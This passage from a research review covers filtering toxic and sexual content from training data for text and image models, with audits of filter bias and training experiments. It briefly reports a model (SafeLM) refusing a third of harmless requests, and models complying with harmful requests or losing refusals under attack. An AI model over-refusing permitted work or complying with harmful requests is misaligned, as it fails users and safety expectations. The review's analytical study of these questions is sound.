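| HateSonar | 4.02% | 3.47% |
| DELIMIT | 5.24% | 5.77% |

Keeping only the top third would remove most of the sexual pages but hardly change the share of hate. This makes sense if a lot of pornography on the web consists of keywords and fragments, while racist essays are often written in complete sentences. Longpre and colleagues also found that documents with high Perspective scores had higher average quality scores than documents with low Perspective scores.

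Quality filters also differ from each other. *Nemotron-CC* (2024), which describes a web corpus, compares two quality classifiers on a single Common Crawl archive, one that looks for educational text and one that looks for informative text. Only 368 websites were among the top 1,000 contributors to both classifiers' selections. The corpus's developers combined several classifiers to avoid losing good pages. Today's quality filters may therefore not treat hate speech exactly as these older ones did, so a developer who omits a toxicity filter should at least check how the quality filter handles it.

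### Whose pages disappear

Quality filters remove much more text than toxicity filters, so they have more influence on whose writing a model learns from. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) studied this influence using 10.3 million websites with an "about" page. They extracted the owners' interests, occupations and locations from these pages, then ran ten quality and English-language filters on another page from each site. They didn't test toxicity filters or try to infer race or gender.

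Subject matter had the strongest influence on most of the quality scores. One classifier imitated the filter for OpenAI's GPT-3 by preferring text like Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit. Removing the lowest-scoring 10% of all pages eliminated 33% of home inspectors' pages, while keeping only the highest-scoring 10% retained 38% of news correspondents' pages. Pages from less prestigious occupations tended to score lower, though the relationship was weak. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) likewise found that GPT-3's filter favored writers from wealthy, urban and educated backgrounds, though such factors explained little of the variation in scores.

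Lucy and colleagues found that individuals' pages scored higher than organizations' pages under almost every filter, partly because companies publish many short product listings. They had predicted that professionally edited pages from organizations would do better. They also found no significant link between a country's wealth and its scores, although one was expected.

Location mattered most for the language filters. One, CLD2, removed pages associated with Eastern Asia 2.4 times as often as pages associated with Northern Europe, although an earlier check had classified all of them as English. Some pages contained passages in another language, and in others the software misclassified the names of people, places or products as foreign text. CLD2 could therefore remove an English page about a festival in Taiwan before any toxicity filter scored it.

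### Filters compared with guardrails

In June 2026, Stranisci and colleagues compared pretraining filters with guardrails, which are classifiers that check a model's inputs and outputs during use. The guardrails were Meta's Llama Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge, which comes from academic research. They ran four filters on 102,727 documents from the same Common Crawl archive: the two word lists, the *Dolma* classifier and HateBERT, a neural classifier based on posts from banned Reddit communities. A total of 72,659 sentences were flagged by at least one filter.

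MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agreed fairly well with each other (kappa 0.60). The Shutterstock list agreed with each of them at 0.50, better than Llama Guard did (0.34 and 0.30). This is surprising because the list dates from 2012, while Llama Guard is a language model like the other two. The list, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard probably all react to sexual text, whereas Llama Guard puts more weight on privacy and copyright. The other filters agreed only weakly with every guardrail.

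The guardrails also classified 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged, and labeled between 1.5% and 4.2% of them unsafe, depending on the guardrail. About two-thirds of Llama Guard's unsafe labels were for intellectual property or privacy, which none of the filters was built to detect. Qwen3Guard's most frequent categories were nonviolent crime and politically sensitive topics. MD-Judge labeled 2,948 sentences unsafe under "representation and toxicity", which three of the four filters target. Some of these sentences must be harmful text that the filters missed, but others are probably harmless and were mislabeled, because the guardrails were designed to check conversations, not web text.

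### Flag rates for different groups

Stranisci and colleagues then looked at which people the flagged sentences mentioned, and report how often each system flagged sentences about each group.

| System | Men | Women | Cisgender | Transgender | Western Europe | Central America |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock list | 47.3% | 61.4% | 48.5% | 76.8% | 46.4% | 99.3% |
| Hatebase list | 6.0% | 6.0% | 5.7% | 3.5% | 15.1% | 0.2% |
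| *Dolma* classifier | 23.5% | 25.5% | 23.0% | 20.5% | 29.0% | 8.1% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Llama Guard | 19.4% | 30.1% | 21.5% | 38.1% | 6.5% | 95.9% |
| MD-Judge | 31.3% | 43.3% | 33.0% | 48.1% | 26.9% | 65.9% |
| Qwen3Guard | 42.1% | 56.5% | 43.6% | 68.3% | 37.9% | 98.7% |

The paper concludes that all the filters and guardrails flag marginalized groups too often. The table doesn't support this for Hatebase and the *Dolma* classifier, which flagged sentences about transgender people and Central Americans less often than sentences about the comparison groups.

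A more basic problem is that the percentages are shares of sentences that at least one filter flagged. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 sentences about each of two groups, and a word list flags 50 in each. If other filters flag 50 more sentences about the first group but only 15 more about the second, the word list's rate is 50% for the first group and 77% for the second, even though it flagged the same number in each. The 76.8% for transgender people therefore doesn't mean that the Shutterstock list would remove three-quarters of all sentences about them, or even that it removes those sentences more often than sentences about other groups. For women, the earlier audit is better evidence because it started from all mentions.

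The guardrail figures have a similar weakness. They may be high for transgender people because more of the flagged sentences about them were pornographic, in which case the high figures would be due more to the content of the web than to the guardrails.

The figures for Central America are extreme enough to need an explanation, but the researchers don't give one or report how many sentences the figures are based on. Rates near 100% from three very different systems could come from many near-copies of one text, such as an advertisement for pornography. The researchers allowed for similarity between sentences from the same document when they calculated kappa, but not when they calculated these rates, so the rates may look more certain than they are.

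### Two raters and 500 sentences

Two linguistics students, a man and a woman, reviewed 500 of the sentences. They would have kept 88.5% of those that a filter had flagged and 91.3% of those that a guardrail had flagged.

The sample deliberately included more sentences on which the systems disagreed. Those are likely to be the doubtful cases, so the acceptable share of everything that filters remove from the web is probably lower than 88.5%. Suppose raters would keep 95% of the flagged sentences on which the systems disagree and 40% of those on which they agree. They would then keep about 90% of a sample in which nine-tenths of the sentences are disputed, but only about 68% of one in which half are.

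Unusually, the students had to weigh the harm of keeping a text against the harm of removing it, so they could keep a sentence that they considered offensive. Their answers matched for 85% of the sentences, but kappa was only 0.46, because most answers were "keep". If both chose "remove" equally often, these figures imply that each chose it for about 17% of the sentences, and that they agreed on fewer than four in ten of the sentences that either wanted to remove. Stranisci and colleagues describe the review as a first pass that can't capture differences between cultures.

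The students' reasons are more informative than the percentages. The researchers sorted them into categories and paired those that concern the same subject.

| Subject | Reason to remove | Sentences | Reason to keep | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex work | Treats sex workers as goods | 41 | Makes sex workers visible | 22 |
| Race | Racial objectification | 32 | Represents a group | 37 |
| Politics | Slanted framing | 17 | Expresses a political view | 54 |
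| Risk | Invites risky behavior | 35 | Gives practical information | 76 |
| Hate | Hate speech or discrimination | 14 | First-person testimony | 16 |

Some of these conflicts are easy to resolve. The students counted an advertisement for cannabis sweets as an invitation to risky behavior, and a sentence on how doctors scrape a wart to examine it as practical information. By their standard, all the filters were wrong to pass the advertisement, and the *Dolma* classifier was wrong to flag the sentence about the wart. A better classifier could learn to tell the two apart.

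It would have more trouble with sex work. The students' reasons supported removing an advertisement for webcam performers, as objectifying, but keeping one for call girls in Hyderabad, because sex workers might otherwise feel unrepresented. The two texts are similar, and all three guardrails classified both as unsafe. The case for keeping the second seems weak, since an agency's sales pitch reveals little about sex workers' lives. The case would be much stronger for a sex worker's own account of the job.

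In the political example, the author accuses the Democratic Party of letting in large numbers of foreigners to gain voters. No filter flagged the text, but all three guardrails did. One student worried that removing it would lose a political point of view. Another reader could object, without contradicting the student, that it spreads a false and hostile story about immigrants.

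## Models trained with and without toxic text

To find out whether removing toxic text improves a model, researchers train otherwise identical models on different versions of a corpus. Experiments between 2021 and 2023 found that models trained on filtered text write less toxic text but do worse at some other tasks. Several experiments since 2025 suggest that filtering can also make a model harder to correct afterwards.

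### The early experiments

Welbl and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, and three more on copies of C4 filtered with Perspective. Filtering at thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 kept 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents. Each model wrote 25 continuations of every prompt in *RealToxicityPrompts*, and also generated text without a prompt. The table shows how often at least one of the 25 texts scored above 0.5. The last row is for the model trained on unfiltered C4, with a separate classifier rejecting toxic outputs and up to four attempts allowed.

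| Model | No prompt | Non-toxic prompt | Toxic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered C4 | 16% | 44% | 87% |
| Threshold 0.2 | 9% | 28% | 63% |
| Threshold 0.1 | 11% | 20% | 56% |
| Threshold 0.05 | 4% | 17% | 41% |
| Unfiltered, toxic outputs rejected | 1% | 5% | 31% |

Rejecting outputs worked better than even the strictest corpus filter, and it left the corpus intact. Using both lowered the figure for toxic prompts to 8%. Human ratings of toxicity fell too. Perspective's remaining false positives often contained identity terms, and 30% of the strictest model's outputs that scored above 0.5 included the word "gay".

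The team's main measure of how much filtering harmed the model was loss, the average penalty per token for predicting a text badly. The strictest filter raised the loss to about that of an unfiltered model less than a third of the size. Loss rose most on toxic text, by 0.9 on documents that scored 0.5 or more, compared with 0.17 on those that scored below 0.1. Perplexity, the exponential of loss, rose by 146% and 19% respectively. With the threshold of 0.2, perplexity rose by 72% on the most toxic documents and only 3% on the least toxic.

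A developer who filters out abuse wants the model to predict abuse badly, so the increase on harmless text matters more. Some of that increase may be due to having less training text rather than to the content that was removed. The team saw no signs of overfitting, but didn't report a comparison with a model trained on a random 22% of C4.

Filtering also raised loss unevenly across groups. The increase was larger on Wikipedia sentences about actresses than on those about actors, and larger on tweets in African American English than on tweets in White-aligned English. Human raters found replies to prompts in both dialects less toxic after filtering. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average toxicity score fell from 0.11 to 0.02 for African American English and from 0.10 to 0.04 for White-aligned English, though each figure comes from only 100 samples.

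In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021), Xu, Pathak and colleagues found larger gaps when they altered a finished model, GPT-2, instead of its corpus. They tested four methods: training it further on non-toxic comments, steering its word choices in two ways, and rejecting its toxic outputs. One steering method multiplied perplexity on harmless tweets by 2.1 when they were in White-aligned English and by 4.3 when they mentioned minorities. With all four methods, the model strayed from the topic more often when the prompt was in African American English.

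Xu and colleagues attribute their result to the labels. All four methods relied on Jigsaw's Civil Comments, and text by and about minorities is labeled toxic too often in toxicity datasets. Their experiment didn't test corpus filtering, but a corpus filter trained on the same labels would probably remove the same kinds of text.

### The inverse filter

Longpre and colleagues trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each, some of them on versions of C4 filtered with Perspective instead of the word list. The models trained on the most heavily filtered text generated the least toxic text but were the worst at recognizing toxicity, even after further training on labeled examples. This is a drawback for anyone building a moderation tool or corpus filter from such a model.

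The team also tried an inverse filter, which removes the documents with the lowest toxicity scores and keeps the rest. The resulting model recognized toxicity best on every test set. It also answered questions unrelated to toxicity better, as the table shows.

| Documents kept | Share of data | Average change in question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.06 (inverse filter) | 92% | +1.7 |
| All | 100% | 0 |
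| Below 0.95 | 98% | +0.2 |
| Below 0.9 | 95% | −0.7 |
| Below 0.7 | 86% | −1.2 |
| Below 0.5 | 76% | −2.0 |
| Below 0.3 | 61% | −2.7 |

The paper doesn't explain the gain from the inverse filter. The pages with the lowest scores may be dull ones, such as product listings, that a model learns little from. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the losses lower in the table may be due to having less data. But a smaller corpus isn't always worse, since a quality filter that kept only 46% of C4 improved question answering by 0.7.

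The thresholds in the two studies are not comparable. A threshold of 0.5 removed 24% of the data in this study, but Welbl and colleagues found that only 0.6% of C4's documents scored that high. Part of the gap arises because their copy of C4 had already been filtered with the word list and because high-scoring documents are longer than average, but the teams probably also scored documents differently.

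### Adding toxic text on purpose

Most people now use a pretrained model only after developers have trained it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Developers often also give it a standing prompt about how to behave. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, therefore measured toxicity after such corrections. They trained models with one billion parameters on a fixed amount of C4, about 20 billion tokens, plus enough 4chan posts to make up between 0% and 25% of the data, with two models for each mixture.

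They expected toxic text to help because of how models represent concepts. A model's internal state is a long list of numbers, or vector, and a concept such as toxicity often corresponds to a direction in the space of these vectors. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept *i* as its largest overlap with any other concept:

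*E*ᵢ = max |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ| over all *j* ≠ *i*,

where *v*ᵢ is a vector of length 1 that points in the concept's direction. At 0, a developer can change the concept without affecting any other. At 1, it shares a line with another concept, and changing one changes both.

In a toy network with 12 features and four dimensions, rare features became less entangled as the researchers added more examples of them. By analogy, a model that has seen little abuse may represent it in much the same direction as something harmless. The evidence from the full-sized models is more modest. Simple classifiers that read the models' internal states recognized toxic text about one percentage point more accurately, on average, in the model trained with 25% 4chan than in the model trained without it. The gain was larger in the parts of the model where the classifiers were most accurate, which are the parts used for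 steering.

Steering shifts the model's internal state away from the toxic direction while it generates text. The table gives average toxicity scores from 0 to 100 for continuations of two sets of prompts and the loss on ordinary web text.

| Model | ToxiGen prompts | *RealToxicityPrompts* | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean data, prompted | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 |
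| Clean data, weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean data, strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% toxic data | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% toxic data, prompted | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
| 10% toxic data, weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% toxic data, strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without correction, the model trained on toxic data was more toxic than the clean model (49.5 compared with 41.4). A prompt asking for respectful output reduced its score to 29.1. The clean model scored 32.1 with the same prompt, so the model trained on toxic data scored only three points lower on this test and six points lower on the other. With weak steering, which barely increased loss, the difference was 20 points on the ToxiGen prompts but only about five on *RealToxicityPrompts*. Strong steering nearly eliminated toxicity on the ToxiGen prompts, but perplexity was then 88% higher than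 for the uncorrected clean model.

The benefit also depended on the type of later training. After ordinary fine-tuning on example conversations, the two models scored almost the same on the ToxiGen prompts (39.3 for clean data and 37.6 for 10% toxic data). After direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favor the better of two answers, the gap was much wider (38.9 and 27.5).

Li and colleagues also attacked the strongly steered models with 200 harmful requests. The attacks succeeded 46% of the time against the clean model and 38.5% against the model trained with toxic text, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

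The paper claims to give a "definitive answer" on whether to filter toxic text, but that claim is too strong for evidence from small models, a single source of toxic text and toxicity scores from Perspective. Training data that is 10% 4chan also contains far more abuse than a normal web corpus. With 5% 4chan, the gain from preference training was less than half as large as with 10%, and with more than 10%, the steered models became more toxic again. Anyone who downloads the model can leave out the prompt or the steering and get the more toxic version.

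### Training only on safe text

Maini and colleagues tested much stricter filtering. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models either on their raw corpus or only on pages with a safety score of 0. Their scale is so broad that this excluded a lot of ordinary writing along with the abuse.

All their models then received the same training in following instructions and refusing harmful requests, after which they complied with almost none. To test whether this would last, the team trained the models further on school mathematics problems. The model trained on the raw corpus then complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, and the safe-only model with 43.8%. Maini and colleagues conclude that a model that has never seen unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. The five-point gap is weak evidence for this, since two training runs can differ by chance, but it counts against the common assumption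 that the safe-only model would be clearly safer.

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) continued this work, using the same data and involving some of the same researchers. They trained four models on 600 billion tokens. One was trained only on safe text. The other three were also given rewritten versions of the unsafe pages and examples of refusals, starting at the beginning of pretraining, 20% of the way through or 60% of the way through.

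With ordinary text generation, the safe-only model was the least safe of the four immediately after pretraining. It also answered 6.0% of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, compared with 12.7% for the model that received the extra material from the start. The experiment shows that adding safety material is better than deletion alone. It did not test whether deletion is worse than leaving the toxic text in, because none of the four models was trained on the raw corpus.

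The best time to start adding the material was after 20% to 60% of pretraining for ordinary generation, but at the beginning for a method that relies on tags. Starting earlier also meant training on more of the material, so the effect of timing is harder to isolate. The researchers note that the models trained on the most added material were not consistently the safest, so the amount can't be the only explanation.

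### Tagging, rewriting and commentary

Developers can label toxic text instead of deleting it, so that the model learns what abuse looks like and that it belongs to a separate category. *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* does this by attaching to each text either its Perspective score or a sentence stating whether it is toxic. The user then asks the finished model for text with the non-toxic label. In Li and colleagues' tests, the two versions roughly halved toxicity on the ToxiGen prompts, to 22.0 and 19.0, but hardly reduced it on *RealToxicityPrompts*. Loss rose from 2.60 to about 2.72, perhaps because the labels make the training text less natural.

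Maini and colleagues instead scattered a warning marker through unsafe pages, at about 5% of positions. As the trained model writes, a search algorithm compares several possible continuations by estimating how likely the marker is to follow each. It discards the half most likely to be followed by the marker, then chooses the most natural of the rest. This steers the model away from text that resembles the unsafe pages, but only if the person running the model uses the algorithm.

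Rewriting keeps a page's subject but removes the harmful treatment of it. Maini and colleagues had a Llama model rewrite pages with scores of 1 to 3 in forms such as lessons or conversations. One page contained little more than a caption for a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. In the rewritten version, a child asks about the picture and a parent explains lynching and racism. The published excerpt mentions neither Duluth nor 1920, so rewriting can lose facts even when it adds an explanation.

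The team turned the worst pages, those scored 4 or 5, into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why. It also turned these dialogues into articles on ethics. The table shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded after the mathematics training, as the team added each kind of material.

| Training data | Successful requests |
|---|---|
| Raw corpus | 38.8% |
| Safe pages only | 43.8% |
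| Safe and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| Refusals added | 25.1% |
| Ethics articles added | 20.0% |
| Warning markers added | about 8% |

The markers had to be there during pretraining. When the team introduced them only in later training, about 30% of requests succeeded.

Some of this improvement may come from refusing harmless requests. Maini and colleagues found no increase in such refusals, but Minder and colleagues found that the published SafeLM model refused 33% of harmless requests, about twice as many as their own models did. After they replaced its later training with their own, it refused 17%, but more attacks succeeded.

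Other teams report differing results from rewriting toxic text. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) reports that models trained on a rewritten corpus were much less toxic and wrote only slightly worse text. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) describes very small models trained on a corpus in which 3.4% of sentences were toxic or hateful. Rewriting those sentences with a large Llama model reduced social bias surprisingly little, possibly because Llama introduced its own biases. Deleting them reduced bias significantly but slightly harmed performance.

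The BabyLM team also deleted an equal number of non-toxic sentences for comparison, which Welbl and colleagues had not done. Performance fell by the same amount as when the team deleted toxic sentences, but bias fell less. In this experiment, then, removing toxicity reduced bias by more than deleting text alone, and the drop in performance came from having less text. A developer with plenty of spare text could avoid that drop by replacing what the filter removes.

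Minder and colleagues left the toxic text unchanged and added commentary. They had a Qwen model judge passages by a written set of values in first-person reflections averaging 53 tokens. They inserted these reflections into every document that SafeLM's classifier had flagged and into an equally sized sample of harmless documents. They trained models with three billion parameters on 500 billion tokens and compared them with one trained on the corpus without reflections and one that learned nothing from the flagged documents.

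All the models trained with commentary resisted attacks better than both the plain and the filtered model. Those trained on it from the start of pretraining also chose the risky option about 18 percentage points less often than the plain model in moral dilemmas that the training had not covered. Filtering did not produce this improvement. This is only a weak test of filtering, because the audit of SafeLM's classifier suggests that most of the flagged documents were probably harmless.

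In a smaller version of the experiment, the researchers let a model learn from the reflections but not from the harmful documents around them. It followed the written values barely better than a model without reflections. This fits Li and colleagues' view that a model benefits from learning the unwanted text itself. But the gains from reflections are fragile. The improvement in moral dilemmas appeared only when later training used the same kind of reflections, and the model lost its resistance to harmful requests when the chat format changed or when its refusal mechanism was attacked directly.

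### Why the results conflict

The findings conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers measured different things. In the experiments by Welbl, Longpre and Li and their colleagues, models trained on cleaner text wrote less toxic text as long as nobody corrected them afterwards. Maini, Sam and their colleagues mainly counted how often models complied with harmful requests. A model can write politely and still explain how to commit fraud, so filtering could make a model's writing less toxic but also make it comply with more harmful requests.

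The filters also removed different material. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) filtered text related to biological weapons out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training, on 300 million tokens, intended to teach them this knowledge. The same team tested filtered models from Maini and colleagues' project and found that they did not consistently resist harmful retraining better than unfiltered ones.

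O'Brien and colleagues suspect the difference is between knowledge and tendencies. Precise facts about a virus appear in few documents, so a filter can remove nearly all of them. Insulting someone or agreeing to a harmful request takes no special knowledge, and a model can piece the behavior together from ordinary text. This would explain why removing medical text didn't cause the problem Maini and colleagues found. Rathi and Radford report that models trained without medical tokens learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did.

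Later training can also change how the models compare, so tests at different stages can lead to opposite conclusions. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the model trained on 4chan was more toxic before correction and less toxic after it. Right after pretraining, Maini and colleagues' standard model complied with 44% of harmful requests, and their model with the added safety material complied with 11%. The two looked equally safe after safety training, but the gap reappeared after the mathematics training.

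The effect of model size is the least certain. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computing power. That result concerns knowledge and may not apply to toxicity. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) studied quality filters and found that unfiltered web text gave better results than filtered text when models were large enough and trained for long enough. If toxicity filters behave similarly, a filter that helps a small model could make a large one worse. All the toxicity experiments described here used models with at most three billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial models.

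The current evidence for filtering is strongest for models that people will use without much further training. It is much weaker for models that will go through extensive safety training, where adding explanations and refusals has worked better than only deleting toxic text.

### An experiment that could settle it

A better experiment would start from one ordinary web corpus with carefully checked labels and train models on four versions of it. The first would be complete, the second would lack the toxic pages, and the third would lack an equal amount of randomly chosen harmless text. The fourth would replace the toxic pages with non-toxic discussions of the same subjects, such as news reports about hate groups instead of the groups' own posts.

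Each explanation for the poor results of safe-only training predicts a different pattern. The table shows how safe each model should be after safety training under each explanation, compared with the model trained on the complete corpus.

| If a model needs | Toxic pages removed | Random pages removed | Toxic pages replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of abuse | Less safe | Same | Less safe |
| Knowledge of the subject | Less safe | Same | Same |
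| More text | Less safe | Less safe | Same |

Researchers would have to test every model straight after pretraining, after safety training and again after unrelated training. They should measure both toxic writing and compliance with harmful requests, and have people rather than the filter's own classifier judge a sample of the outputs. Repeating the experiment separately with pornography, hate speech and criminal instructions would show whether the results depend on the type of text.

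Training each of the four versions three times would take only about 2,300 processor-hours at the scale of Li and colleagues' models, since each of their runs took less than 12 hours on 16 processors. At the scale of Minder and colleagues' models, it would take roughly 75 times as much computation, or more than 170,000 processor-hours. Testing whether the results hold for larger models would take even more, and probably only a large developer could afford it.

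## The image filter for DALL·E 2

Developers of image generators filter their training data of captioned pictures much as others filter text. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, published in June 2022, describes such a filter in unusual detail for a commercial developer. DALL·E 2 generated pictures from written prompts, and OpenAI trained it on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet. The company removed graphic violence and sexual content so that the model would not produce either on request or by accident.

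### How OpenAI built the filter

OpenAI wrote a specification for each category and collected a few hundred positive and negative examples to train a classifier. A few hundred examples can't represent hundreds of millions of images, so the company used active learning, in which the current classifier helps choose the images that people label next.

To find false positives, OpenAI set the threshold so low that the classifier flagged almost every violent or sexual image it could recognize, along with an even larger number of harmless ones. People then labeled the flagged images, and OpenAI trained the next version on the corrections. Most of the images were harmless, so the labelers saw relatively few disturbing ones. But this method couldn't find violent or sexual images that the classifier missed, because nobody looked at the unflagged images.

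To find those misses, OpenAI trained hundreds of versions of the classifier on different parts of the labeled set and tested each on the rest. This showed which kinds of violent or sexual images the classifier tended to miss. OpenAI then searched the unlabeled collection for similar-looking images for people to label. The method works only if the labeled set already contains an example of each kind of miss.

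For the final run, OpenAI chose a threshold that favored recall over precision. It reasoned that developers can always teach a model more later, but can't easily make it forget something. The filter removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images didn't violate OpenAI's content policy, so precision was below 50%. At those rates, filtering 300 million images would remove more than 7.5 million acceptable ones. OpenAI didn't publish the filter's recall.

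### Why women disappeared

OpenAI tested the filter by training two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. The filtered model produced less explicit content. But for the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model drew more men than women, and the filtered model drew almost only men.

The captions showed a similar shift. Filtering reduced the frequency of the word "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%, so the ratio of "woman" to "man" fell by about 9%. That drop seems too small to explain why nearly all female CEOs disappeared from the generated images. The filter may have removed women from some kinds of pictures much more often than from others, or the model may have exaggerated the imbalance. OpenAI gives no counts of the generated images, so the size of the change in them is unclear.

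OpenAI suggested two reasons why the filter removed more images of women than of men. The dataset may have shown women in sexualized contexts more often, in which case even a perfect filter would have this effect. The classifiers may also have wrongly flagged harmless images of women.

Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, found the second problem in three other classifiers. They used photographs from two public datasets: GCC, which was collected from the web with little selection, and MSCOCO, which contains everyday scenes. They treated all the photographs as acceptable. The table shows the share that each classifier flagged as sexual or otherwise unsafe.

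| Classifier | Women, GCC | Men, GCC | Women, MSCOCO | Men, MSCOCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION's classifier | 18.5% | 0.7% | 5.1% | 0.8% |
| Stable Diffusion's safety checker | 5.5% | 4.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| NSFW-CNN | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.2% |

Most of the flagged women were doing ordinary things such as eating or playing sports. LAION's classifier seemed to react mainly to faces, especially women's. In one picture it focused on a woman's face although the man beside her was wearing much less. Some of the GCC photographs may be suggestive, which would make the 18.5% figure too high, and the audit didn't cover OpenAI's classifiers. Still, the audit makes it plausible that classifier error contributes to OpenAI's problem, as it plausibly does in the text filters that remove women's names more often than men's.

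### Reweighting the remaining images

OpenAI corrected the imbalance by changing how much each remaining image counted in training. In its example, a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs from a collection that is half cats and half dogs. Counting every remaining dog twice restores the balance.

In a real collection, nobody can list every affected group in advance. OpenAI therefore trained another classifier on equal numbers of images from the unfiltered and filtered datasets, to estimate which dataset an image came from. Each image's weight was

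weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image).

An image with an 80% probability of coming from the unfiltered dataset gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. The table applies the formula to 100 cats and 100 dogs, assuming that the classifier can distinguish them only by species.

| | Cats | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Images before filtering | 100 | 100 |
| Images after filtering | 50 | 25 |
| Share before filtering | 50% | 50% |
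| Share after filtering | 67% | 33% |
| P(unfiltered \| image) | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Weight | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Images × weight | 37.5 | 37.5 |

The method works only if this classifier is imprecise. Each surviving image makes up 1/200 of the original collection and 1/75 of the filtered one, whether it shows a cat or a dog. A classifier that learned exactly which images the filter keeps would give them all the same weight, 75/200, and the imbalance would remain. To avoid this, OpenAI used a very simple classifier on top of a small version of CLIP, its model for matching images with text. This classifier could recognize broad groups but could not predict the filter's decision on each image.

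After further training with these weights, the filtered model behaved much more like the unfiltered one. In the weighted dataset, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were within about 1% of their original values. But the weights were meant to match the unfiltered dataset, so the model would still draw more male than female CEOs. Reweighting also can't replace a type of picture that the filter removed entirely. If no pictures of female swimmers remain, extra weight on portraits of women will correct the frequency of "woman" without teaching the model what female swimmers look like.

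OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that, for its next model, the company relaxed its broad filters for sex and violence and added narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexualization and hateful imagery. This left more training data and reduced the bias against generating women. Early versions of DALL·E 3 sometimes drew sexualized people for innocent prompts, such as one about a picnic, so OpenAI also used a classifier to check the finished images.

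### What LAION-5B's safeguards missed

Outsiders couldn't inspect OpenAI's training images, but they could inspect LAION-5B, a public collection of 5.85 billion image links and captions drawn from Common Crawl. Developers trained Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, on parts of it. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) explain in *LAION-5B* that LAION, the nonprofit behind the collection, tried to remove illegal images but only tagged other offensive ones, so that users could decide what to exclude. LAION's classifier for sexual content flagged 3% of the images. The team warned that harmful images would probably get through and that the tags couldn't guarantee a safe subset, and said that only academic researchers should use the collection.

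In December 2023, Thiel's *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* reported that LAION-5B contained child sexual abuse material. He compared hashes (digital fingerprints) of its images with databases of known abuse images, and also used classifiers and searches for similar images. According to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers didn't view the abuse images themselves and reported the matches to child-protection organizations. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023) put the number of suspected instances at 3,226, of which outside experts had validated 1,008. LAION withdrew the dataset.

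Ordinary spot checks would almost certainly have missed these images. Even if all 3,226 are counted, a random sample of 1,000 images would have had about a 1 in 1,800 chance of including at least one.

LAION had tagged most of the images as unsafe. LAION (2024) reports that the overwhelming majority of the matches scored above 0.99 on its classifier's 0-to-1 scale, although Thiel supplied hashes for 92 images that scored below 0.95. The separate filter for illegal content had failed, and because LAION kept images that it had tagged as merely offensive, a high score didn't lead to removal.

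The discovery also changed how researchers explained some models' ability to generate such material. Fortune (2023) reported that many had assumed models combined what they had learned from adult pornography and harmless photographs of children. Models may still do this, so removing the abuse images may not eliminate the ability.

### The 2024 re-release

LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. LAION compared its links and stored image hashes with 16.2 million hashes from British and Canadian child-protection organizations, and with others from Thiel. It then removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that Stanford had validated. No one at LAION had to open a suspect link to do this.

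LAION calls 2,236 an upper limit, since many of the links were probably dead. But that limit covers only material its partners already knew about. Thiel had also found new images that outside parties later verified. LAION's hashes match only identical files, so they would miss a resized copy of a known image.

LAION published two versions of the collection. For the more permissive one, it also removed 65 million links that had both an unsafe score above 0.95 and suspicious words in the caption, about 29,000 for every match with a known abuse image. For the stricter one, it removed all 176 million links that scored above 0.45. Leu and colleagues tested LAION's classifier at a threshold of 0.7, so at 0.45 it probably flags even more harmless pictures of women.

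LAION concluded that current filters alone cannot reliably keep abuse images out, and urged other developers to use hash lists from expert organizations. It still advises against using the collection in commercial products.

### Unsafe images from a "0% unsafe" pool

In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) tested how much filtering reduces unsafe output. LlavaGuard, a classifier covering nine categories including nudity, violence, hate and weapons, flagged 1.2% of their 7.94 million AI-generated images. They then trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter model on seven versions of this collection, adding copies of unsafe images to reach unsafe shares of 5% and 9.6% in the large versions.

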